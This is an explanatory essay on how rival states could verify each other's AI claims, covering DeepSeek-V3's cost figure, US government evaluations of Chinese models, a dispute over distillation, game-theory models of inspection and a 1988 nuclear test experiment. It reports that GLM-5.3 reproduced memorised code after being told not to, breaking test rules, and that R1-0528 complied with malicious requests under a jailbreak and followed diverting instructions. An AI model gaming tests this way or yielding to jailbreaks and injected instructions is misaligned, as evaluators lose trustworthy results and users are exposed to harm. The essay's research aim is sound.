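# Neutral international verification of AI claims, and whether shared secure facilities could ease tension between rival states

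## What an AI claim is and why rivals cannot check it: the example of DeepSeek

International verification of AI claims is the problem of how one state can check whether another state, or a company under another state's laws, is telling the truth about its artificial intelligence. An AI claim is a statement by a state or company about how it built, tested or used an AI system, or about the computing power behind it. For example, a company might announce what a model cost to train, or a government might say that a new data centre serves its hospitals, not its army. Rivals make plans based on whether they believe such claims.

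Verification is any process that gives one party well-grounded confidence that another party's claim is true. The party making the claim is the prover, and the party that wants it checked is the verifier. Under a mutual agreement, each side is both. Verification is unilateral when the verifier works without the prover's help, using satellite images, intelligence or information the prover has made public. It is cooperative when the prover takes part, for instance by allowing inspectors or instruments on its premises.

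Arms control has relied on both unilateral and cooperative checks for decades. Washington and Beijing learn about each other's AI almost entirely through unilateral checks. Some researchers want to add cooperative ones, the most ambitious being a secure data centre that rivals would build and guard together, and the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board has published a brief on verifying advanced AI. The case for such schemes depends on how much states can verify unilaterally, and a claim about money by the Chinese company DeepSeek is a good test of that.

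### The price of DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released a language model called V3 and said its training run cost $5.576 million. That was a small fraction of what most observers assumed American developers spent on comparable models. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip whose performance Nvidia had reduced to comply with American export limits. If the figure was right, and meant what many readers took it to mean, those limits were achieving less than Washington had hoped.

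A language model consists of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts step by step as the model processes a large amount of text. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights, and it is called an open-weight model because DeepSeek put them online for anyone to download. Text is measured in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion of them. Training takes compute, meaning both the specialised chips and the amount of calculation done on them. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, which is one such chip working for one hour.

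DeepSeek-AI (2024), in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, divided the run into stages:

| Stage | GPU-hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (the main pass through the text) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension (teaching the model to handle longer documents) | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (shaping it into a usable assistant) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

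The dollar column is the middle column times two, because DeepSeek assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour. It did not report having paid that rate, and the figure does not include salaries. The largest omission, which DeepSeek disclosed, is the earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data; the figure covers only the official training of V3. Less obviously, the 2.788 million hours also exclude any spent making another DeepSeek model, from the R1 series, which the company used to help teach V3 to reason during post-training.

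In its technical report, DeepSeek claimed that this run used 2.788 million GPU-hours. The story that grew around that claim, that DeepSeek can build a leading model for under six million dollars, is much broader and does not appear in the report.

American officials later objected to the figure on other grounds. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They called the $5.6 million "misleading" because it leaves out the true cost of data that, they alleged, DeepSeek had taken from American models. This objection is about what a fair price would include, not the number of GPU-hours, and it depends on a second claim, about copying, that outsiders are no better able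 to check.

### What arithmetic can establish

An outsider can at least check whether the reported numbers are consistent with each other. Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to process the token and four to work backwards and adjust the weights. V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, so the calculation uses 37 billion. These parameter counts and the other inputs come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.

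- Operations needed: 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.29 × 10²⁴
- Chip time declared: 2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 9.59 × 10⁹ seconds
- Implied speed: 3.29 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.59 × 10⁹ ≈ 343 trillion operations per second per chip

Nvidia rates this chip at roughly 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and about double that in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work. A speed of 343 trillion is about a third of the 16-bit rating and a sixth of the 8-bit rating, which is ordinary for a large training run, where chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. DeepSeek's reported cluster of 2,048 chips would need about 54 days to supply 2.664 million GPU-hours, which is consistent with the company's statement that pre-training took less than two months.

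The claim is therefore coherent, but this kind of arithmetic can only set a minimum for the GPU-hours the run needed, here about 460,000, and no maximum. If DeepSeek had declared 400,000 GPU-hours, the implied speed would have been about 2,280 trillion operations a second, which is more than the chip can do at any precision DeepSeek used, so the claim would have been impossible. If the real run took twice the declared hours, the implied speed would drop to 171 trillion, which is slow but possible. The check would therefore miss an understatement by half.

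Another weakness is that all but one of the inputs rest on DeepSeek's word. Anyone can download the weights and count the parameters, but the weights don't reveal how many tokens were used in training, how many failed runs came before, or how many chips were in the building. A company that wanted to publish a false figure could do the same division beforehand and choose numbers that agree.

DeepSeek and its suppliers surely hold better evidence, such as job logs from the cluster, electricity records and purchase orders for chips. But showing it to American officials during a dispute over export controls would reveal how the company trains its models and what hardware it owns. Specialists call this the transparency-security trade-off, because the information that proves a claim may also help a rival to copy, spy or attack.

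### An American test of Chinese models

The weights themselves were open to inspection, and the American government examined them through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Its main tasks stayed much the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.

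CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and other federal agencies. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*, CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's online service, so DeepSeek could not have tuned the answers for CAISI.

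NIST published the findings on September 30, 2025, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model matched V3.1's performance at 35% lower average cost. When given a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. TechRepublic reported that V3.1 scored 40% on the Cybench hacking exercises, compared with 74% for GPT-5, and 55% on a benchmark of real software repairs, compared with 63 to 67% for American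 systems.

CAISI measured what it costs to use the models, not to train them, so its results do not test the $5.576 million figure. Running a finished model reveals almost nothing about how many chip-hours went into training it.

Lutnick presented the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and announced that "American AI dominates". In Hong Kong, the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) highlighted the phrase "adversary AI". Even a Chinese official with no view on the benchmarks could draw conclusions from that phrase about who had ordered the test and why. President Trump's AI Action Plan had publicly directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models.

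CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results, however, put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

CAISI scored the models using item response theory, a method from school examinations. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Fitting this formula to all the results yields one score per model. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so the 460-point gap implies that GPT-5.5's odds are about twelve times V4 Pro's.

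The two accounts can differ without either side having lied. CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score. The differences appeared on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On ARC-AGI-2, which measures abstract reasoning, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. PortBench is CAISI's own benchmark, and CAISI has good reason to keep it secret, since a developer who sees the questions can train on them. But from Beijing, it looks like a test that a rival writes, runs and marks. CAISI also said that it had committed to its list of tests in advance and had not chosen them by their results, which is reassuring, but outsiders have to take that on trust too.

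Doubts about the verdict also arose outside China. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared CAISI's account of a widening gap between the two countries with an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, in which the gap stays fairly steady.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed three months later and covered a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, and about level overall with GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old. Small testing decisions can change such results. According to the appendix, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores fell by 5 to 10% without it. For the capability tests, CAISI ran three American models, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and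 GPT-5.5, with their outer layer of safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide what they could do. Neither the public nor a Chinese laboratory can get those versions, so although anyone can rerun the public benchmarks on GLM-5.2, only those given access by the American companies can rerun the American side of the comparison.

There are still fair reasons to believe CAISI. It reported results unfavourable to its own side: V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. Its estimates of China's lag have also fallen. NIST placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, only about four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

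Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It then worked with CAISI to assess Kimi K3, a model from another Beijing company, Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Agreement between the two institutes makes an error less likely, but it does less to reassure a reader in Beijing who suspects bias, because Britain is an American ally.

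That reader would have grown more suspicious during 2026. By October the agency had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, described a unit with $10 million a year and no permanent leader. It had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people the AP interviewed feared that the White House could alter or mute findings to please American companies. Chinese officials can hardly trust the agency's findings about a Chinese company when even American critics have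 this worry.

All of this can be true even if every number CAISI published is correct. An American purchasing officer who wants to know whether V4 Pro can port software has good evidence. But the Chinese government has a report by its main rival that rests partly on secret questions and on access it cannot get, and it loses nothing by dismissing that report. If a Chinese state laboratory published a similar study of American models, the US government would treat it the same way.

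### The dispute over copying

The dispute in September 2026 shows the same difficulty with the roles reversed. American agencies make the claim, and China would want it proved.

Distillation is the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with their own models, as DeepSeek did when it used R1 to improve V3. In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accepted the technique as legitimate but accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of abusing it. The agencies alleged that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They said the companies got around regional blocks using a grey market of relay services, or "transfer stations", and premium subscriptions bought in bulk.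 They described this distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

China's commerce ministry responded within days of the advisory. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models on a large scale. The spokesperson also said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The foreign ministry rejected the charge too, according to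 Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

The dispute involves both a factual question, whether these companies took this much through these accounts, and a question about what counts as theft in an industry where everybody learns from everybody's outputs. A neutral examiner could in principle settle the factual question. But the American companies and their government would hold most of the account logs and payment trails, the records that matter most, and they have their own reasons not to share them. A relay service that hides its customers from Anthropic also makes it harder for Anthropic to prove to a third party who they were.

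A neutral examiner would also question the advisory itself. The NSA, CISA and FBI said DeepSeek had distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Both came out after the period the agencies gave and long after DeepSeek had published V3 and its price, so they could only have been used to train later models. Of the twelve, GPT-4 and GPT-4o clearly predate the December 2024 run. The charge may still be right, and loose drafting would explain the mismatch. But the list is weaker evidence that $5.576 million was a misleading price than its length suggests, and the Chinese government cannot find out what evidence is behind it.

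### Which claims a checker could settle

Given access, claims about compute are probably the easiest AI claims to check, because chips are physical objects, a few companies make them, and they draw a great deal of power. With a count of the chips, power meter readings and the logs of a run, an inspector could test a statement like DeepSeek's directly. The inspector could also use re-execution, which means rerunning a sample of the declared calculation to see whether it gives the declared result. It would still be hard to show that the declaration was complete, since confirming that a run took place as described does not rule out a second, larger run somewhere else.

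Location is the claim that a rival can best check on its own. Satellites can find a very large data centre by its buildings, cooling plant and power lines. But they cannot identify the chips inside, which can be moved to another country within months. To check more than the building, inspectors would have to go inside.

A developer can show that a given collection of text went into a training run, but it is much harder to show that something was left out. Even the developer may be unable to establish that it used no output from American models, because text written by AI models is now all over the web, and a company that gathers trillions of tokens has not read them. A large deliberate purchase of model outputs would leave traces, but a small amount would look much the same whether the company picked it up by accident or on purpose.

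A checker with the weights and the questions can repeat a developer's test. The test can show that a model has an ability but can't conclusively show that it lacks one, because more attempts or a better prompt may bring it out. In the UK AISI and CAISI study of Kimi K3, the model completed the whole simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten. If one in ten is its true rate, a developer who tried three times would see three failures about 73% of the time, and might report in good faith that the model could not complete the attack.

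A passing score can also mislead. The Straits Times reported that, in work by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory after being explicitly told not to, and so reached correct answers while breaking the rules of the test. An examiner who looked only at the score would have missed this. Showing that a model is safe is harder still than showing that it passed a test, and no developer can yet show safety to the standard a rival would want.

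Claims can also concern how a data centre is used, including whether it trains new models or serves existing ones, and whether its customers are banks or missile designers. The operator often knows this, at least in outline, but proving it would expose customers' private work. Once an open-weight model is public, however, its developer cannot see how people use it on private machines. Users can also strip out its safeguards, which the House Homeland Security Committee estimates takes a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

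## How a neutral report could lower tension, and why it might not

The case for neutral verification depends on the idea, from the study of war, that rivals sometimes end up in damaging contests that both would have avoided if each could have believed what the other told it. Even if a checker could settle one of these claims, such as how many GPU-hours a training run used, the two governments would still compete for markets and military advantage, and neither would like the other any better.

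### Private information and the reasons to misstate it

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders go to war instead of settling beforehand. Both sides lose something by fighting, so they would have done better to agree in advance on whatever settlement the war produces.

Part of Fearon's answer is that leaders have private information about their own forces and their willingness to fight. In his example, two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each feels certain of winning, each expects $80 from a war, and no division of $100 gives both sides $80. If they agreed that their chances were even, each would expect $30 from a war, and any division that gave both at least $30 would be at least as good for them as fighting.

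Both states would therefore gain by comparing what they know. But each also wants the larger share, so it has reason to overstate its strength, or to hide a strength that its rival could counter. Announcements that a state can make without risk or sacrifice then carry no information. If a state conceded more whenever its opponent sounded determined, every opponent would sound determined, whether or not it meant to fight.

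Fearon found this pattern in the weeks before the First World War. On 18 July 1914 the German foreign secretary, Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but German leaders gave it little weight because they knew Russia had a reason to give the same warning even if it was bluffing.

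Claims about AI have the same problem. DeepSeek, working under American export limits, had reason to report a low training cost for V3 whether or not the figure was accurate. States can make their claims credible by doing something expensive, and Fearon lists building weapons and mobilising troops among the usual methods. The equivalent in AI would be building more data centres, which is itself part of the race.

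The argument about AI adds that a government will plan for the worse case and build faster if it cannot tell whether its rival is six months behind or six months ahead, and fears falling behind more than wasting money. Its rival sees the building, cannot be sure of its purpose, and does the same. If both sides believed a neutral report, it would remove the part of this buildup that comes from uncertainty, but not the part that comes from ambition. Disbelief also does not always produce fear, since the Germans of 1914 erred by being too confident.

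*Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief published by the UN Scientific Advisory Board in June 2025, warned that major powers increasingly see frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) as a national security priority, which raises the risk of an arms race. It argued that tension would fall if governments had an accepted technical way to check developers' claims, because they would share a trusted source of information about what AI systems can do and where they are heading. The brief was written by independent scientists and does not represent the UN's position.

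The board gave verification three functions: detecting breaches of an agreement, deterring deliberate ones, and building confidence by letting states show that they comply. The third matters most to a state that is keeping its word, because it otherwise has no good way to prove its compliance. The brief asserts that verification lowers tension but offers little argument for it.

### A game with invented numbers

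In a simple model, two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. Restraint might mean keeping training runs below an agreed size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a limit, which a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. The proposal makes verification central because the parties do not trust each other. The payoffs below are made up for illustration, and higher is better.

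| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, a state scores one point more by racing than by showing restraint. So both states race and get 1 point each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) uses the same comparison to explain why states without verification may lose deals that both want.

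Now let a checker catch cheating with probability *p*, and suppose that the rival responds by racing too. A cheat who escapes notice gets 4 and a cheat who is caught gets 1, so on average cheating pays:

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 4 = 4 − 3*p*

Restraint yields 3, so it is the better choice when 3 is greater than 4 − 3*p*, or when *p* is greater than 1/3. A checker that missed 60% of violations would still be good enough. Wagman (2026) likewise argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that perfect verification is impossible, and that the aim should be to make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying is the better choice.

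The threshold rises with the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 10 instead of 4, the expected payoff from cheating would be 10 − 9*p*, and the checker would have to catch about 78% of violations. The calculation also assumes that the rival learns of the cheating in time to catch up. If a few months' head start in AI proved decisive, a state could be caught cheating and still come out ahead, so *p* has to be the chance of being caught early enough.

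Checkers also raise false alarms. Let *q* be the probability that a check wrongly reports a violation by a state that is complying, after which both sides go back to racing. Restraint then pays 3(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 3 − 2*q*, and it beats cheating only if:

*p* > (1 + 2*q*) / 3

The checker must catch more than 40% of violations if its false-alarm rate is 10%, and more than half if that rate is 25%. Making an instrument more sensitive can therefore weaken an agreement. Suppose an adjustment raises detection from 50% to 60% but also raises false alarms from 10% to 30%. The required detection rate then rises from 40% to about 53%, so the margin shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 7, and complying becomes less rewarding. This danger is real in AI because a training run that breaks a limit uses the same chips and much the same software as permitted work.

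### The cost of being inspected

The game above assumes that inspection does not harm the inspected state. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that such harm is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. They argue that a state can dispel its rival's fear of secret cheating, which other theorists had blamed, by letting the rival inspect. Their bargaining model shows that if inspection had no other effect, some level of it would always support a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. The same holds in the game above, where the payoff from cheating falls to 1 as *p* approaches 1, no matter how large the prize.

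But inspectors see more than the violation they are looking for. An inspection that confirms a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. In the game, this transparency-security trade-off becomes a security cost, *s*, that a state pays for being inspected. The agreement is now worth 3 − 2*q* − *s*. A cheat under inspection pays *s* too, so the detection threshold does not move. A state can also decline to sign, however, and get 1 from open racing. It will sign only if:

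3 − 2*q* − *s* > 1

With false alarms at 10%, *s* must stay below 1.8. But *s* tends to grow with the detection rate *p*, because inspectors who find more violations usually see more of everything else. The table shows three ways *s* could rise with *p*, with false alarms still at 10%.

| Security cost | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most detection the state would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
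| *s* = *p* | over 40% | any level | Deal possible |
| *s* = 3*p* | over 40% | under 60% | Deal possible between 40% and 60% |
| *s* = 6*p* | over 40% | under 30% | No deal |

The downside of inspection is less like a fee in Coe and Vaynman's model than it is here, because it comes from the inspecting side's temptation to use what it learns to attack or to arm more effectively. An agreement must be transparent enough to deter the inspected state from cheating and secure enough that the inspecting state does not do better by exploiting its access. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the states reach no agreement.

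The evidence comes from Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. In the 1920s and 1930s the naval powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies and reporters could count them. No inspectors were needed, so *s* was close to zero. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, because factories could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers. Britain resisted inspection, and the Admiralty warned in 1932 that some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know.

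The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles shows how the trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets can ease. Early in the talks, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. It later offered intrusive inspection of a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides judged that the arrangement would catch enough of them.

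Some scholars consider domestic politics the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks at home block agreements because the trade-off keeps inspections too weak to satisfy them. Their account of the 1987 treaty gives the domestic-politics view some support, though. Soviet leaders dropped their objections partly because they concluded that their generals were protecting waste and incompetence more than military secrets. Instruments had improved, but the leaders had also changed their minds, so how large *s* looks depends on who is estimating it.

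AI is a hard case by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. They expect the trade-off to be worst where a capability closely resembles civilian activity and is housed alongside other secrets. A data centre may hold model weights, customers' files and military work on identical racks of chips. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes, and they call the trade-off the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

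A neutral facility is meant to raise *p* without raising *s*. The prover brings its data to the shared data centre, an agreed program examines it there, and only the answer leaves. An information barrier does a similar job for a nuclear warhead. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes the principle that the verifier can be sure the right code ran on the right data, yet sees only the result. If the facility works, it moves a pair of states from the bottom row of the table towards the top.

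Coe and Vaynman list a third-party monitor first among the ways to ease the trade-off. In principle, they write, it avoids the problem altogether, but in practice a state may suspect the monitor of taking sides, or expect its rival to infiltrate the monitor's staff, as the United States reportedly did with UN inspectors in Iraq.

The amount such a facility can raise *p* is also limited, because a government that wants to cheat will pick the route with the least risk. Suppose the facility catches 95% of violations in the computations that states bring to it, while satellites and spies would find an undeclared data centre only 20% of the time. A cheating government would build the undeclared data centre, so the relevant *p* would be 0.2, which is too low even with no false alarms.

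### Whether a neutral checker would be believed

We have assumed so far that the checker's report is honest. Kydd (2003) argued in *Which Side Are You On?* that neutrality can make a mediator less credible, even though we might expect rivals to believe a neutral party most.

One of his examples is the Falklands crisis of 1982. After Argentina seized the islands, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied: "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Haig was telling the truth, but he sympathized with Britain and would have had reason to say the same thing even if he thought the British were bluffing. In 1999, Russia's envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade during NATO's bombing of Serbia, and the Russians told Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a ground attack seriously.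 Russia was Serbia's friend and had no wish to talk it into a needless surrender, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms.

A mediator who wants only to prevent a war, and has no preference about the islands or the province, has the same problem as Haig. They will tell each side that the other is determined to fight, because if both believe it, both will concede something. Both sides know this, so neither believes the mediator. Two cases illustrate this logic but don't prove it, and Kydd acknowledges a competing reading of Kosovo in which Russia no longer shared Serbia's aims and the threat of invasion mattered little.

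An arms inspector usually has to say whether a state is keeping its word, and rarely how determined it is to fight. That task is closer to Kydd's later model in *The Honest Broker* (2005), which divides states into trustworthy ones, which would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it, and untrustworthy ones, which would rather exploit it. In the game above, a state that valued racing alone at 2 instead of 4 would be trustworthy, but it would still race if it expected its rival to race. If *r* is the chance that the rival restrains, restraint pays 3*r* and racing pays 2*r* + (1 − *r*), so the state restrains once *r* exceeds one half. If the state believed a mediator, the mediator could raise its estimate of *r* above one half without any threat of punishment.

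A mediator will be believed only if it is willing to say that one side cannot be trusted, even though saying so may wreck the deal. Kydd (2006) argued that, in a single encounter and with no built-in commitment to honesty, a mediator will be willing to do this only if it cares about the issue, favours a moderate outcome, and does not stand to lose too much from conflict. A mediator that wants only cooperation will be ineffective, and so will one that favours a side. A mediator's wish to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for limited bias or indifference.

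The two models agree about a mediator who wants only peace. They differ on bias, which can help when a state needs to know whether an opponent will fight but hurts when it needs to know whether a partner will cheat. The second result matters more for a body that checks AI agreements. An inspectorate whose jobs and budget depend on a treaty's survival has a motive to overlook a violation. If its staff found 60% of violations but reported only half of those, the effective value of *p* would be 0.3 instead of 0.6, and the agreement would fail a test it would have passed with full reporting.

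Kydd's mediators deal in what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements a speaker can make without giving anything up. Governments have other grounds for believing an instrument, because engineers from both sides can take it apart before use and test it on samples whose answers they already know. They can check a computer program in the same way. Harack points out that all parties can inspect code down to the byte and design it to keep or transmit nothing beyond the agreed result, whereas no one can offer such guarantees about a human inspector. Kydd set aside a branch of economics that treats the mediator as, in effect, an automaton following a fixed rule, because real mediators have preferences. Jointly reviewed code on trusted hardware would come close to such an automaton.

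This is a good reply, but it solves only part of the trust problem and shifts the rest to the hardware and the people involved. States would still have to trust whoever designed and delivered the chips that run the code. The UN Scientific Advisory Board wanted several countries to audit the hardware and software together for hidden back doors, and both the board and Harack doubt that existing confidential computing would withstand a determined great power. Kydd's warning about motives also applies fully to the people who would decide who may enter the building, whether the prover has handed over the right data, and whether an ambiguous result counts as a violation.

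### When accurate information raises tension

Some true reports would make relations worse, most clearly a report that a state has broken the agreement. In the game, such a report sends both sides back to racing. The threat of that outcome deters cheating, so a verification system that could never cause a crisis would not work as a deterrent.

A true report can also reveal weakness. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2002), a working version of the mediation paper, showed that an honest mediator may increase the chance of war. When the mediator reports that an opponent probably won't fight, the listener demands more, and the report is sometimes wrong. In Kydd's numerical example, the mediator's information is mistaken 40% of the time, so a report of weakness raises the listener's confidence only from 50% to 60%. Mediation does harm where the listener was already cautious enough to make large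 concessions, and helps where the listener was overconfident. Uncertainty about a rival's AI may likewise be restraining some governments, and proof that the rival is far behind would remove that restraint.

Proof that a rival is far ahead could be more dangerous. Besides private information, Fearon identified the commitment problem as a cause of war between rational states. A declining state may attack because a rising one cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later, and better information about the rising state does not solve this problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both causes to AI and gives more weight to the commitment problem, which it argues creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. A neutral report that one country was a few months from superintelligence might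 prompt a rival to attack when it would have waited if it were unsure.

Refusing inspection can make an innocent state look guilty. Kydd's working paper suggests that states would accept even an unfavourable mediator if everyone took refusal as a sign of having something to hide. American officials interpreted Iraq's obstruction of UN inspectors this way. But according to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, and Saddam Hussein blocked access mainly to protect himself from a coup. If some innocent states had good reasons to refuse inspection, treating refusal as a sign of guilt would have the same effect as a high false-alarm rate.

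How dangerous a report is depends a good deal on what it covers. A report confirming that every declared training run stayed below an agreed limit would reveal little about who is ahead. The UN Scientific Advisory Board hoped for much more, a common account of what each side's AI can do and where it is heading. Such an account would calm two governments that had each been overestimating the other, but if one really were far ahead, its rival would learn by how much.

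## The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment: two rivals measure each other's nuclear tests

In the Joint Verification Experiment, held in the late summer of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a nuclear device underground while scientists from the other country measured it with their own instruments. The United States had accused the Soviet Union for years of testing bombs larger than a treaty allowed, and the Soviet Union had denied it. Some researchers who want the United States and China to jointly develop ways to check AI claims cite the experiment as a precedent.

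### The accusation

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The director of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger raised the figure after learning that the defense secretary would accept nothing below 150. The treaty remained unratified for sixteen years, although both governments said they were observing it.

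The limit took effect in 1976. The US Air Force's monitoring centre, which relied on seismic stations outside the Soviet Union, then began reporting Soviet tests well above it. Jimmy Carter's administration protested privately, while Ronald Reagan's repeatedly told Congress of "likely" Soviet violations.

To remedy this, the treaty's original protocol required each side, on ratification, to give the other the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct testing area, so that the other could calibrate its instruments. But several senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough, and ratification stalled. The two sides therefore did not exchange these data, which would have improved the measurements, until June 1988.

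### Why a legal test looked illegal

To estimate a yield, seismologists measure the ground waves at many distant stations and average the results into a magnitude. Magnitude is a logarithm, so one extra unit means waves ten times as large. They then convert it into kilotons with a formula fitted to explosions of known yield:

magnitude = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(yield)

The slope *b* is the rate at which magnitude rises with yield, and *a* depends partly on the rock the waves pass through. American analysts had fitted the formula to American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot, and hot rock absorbs much of the energy of P waves, the fast waves that travel through the Earth's interior. The rock beneath the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, is cooler and absorbs less, so an explosion there registered a larger magnitude than one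 of the same yield in Nevada. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, put the difference at about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units.

Suppose the true difference is 0.35 and an analyst ignores it. The error in the estimate is then:

log₁₀(estimated yield ÷ true yield) = 0.35 ÷ *b*

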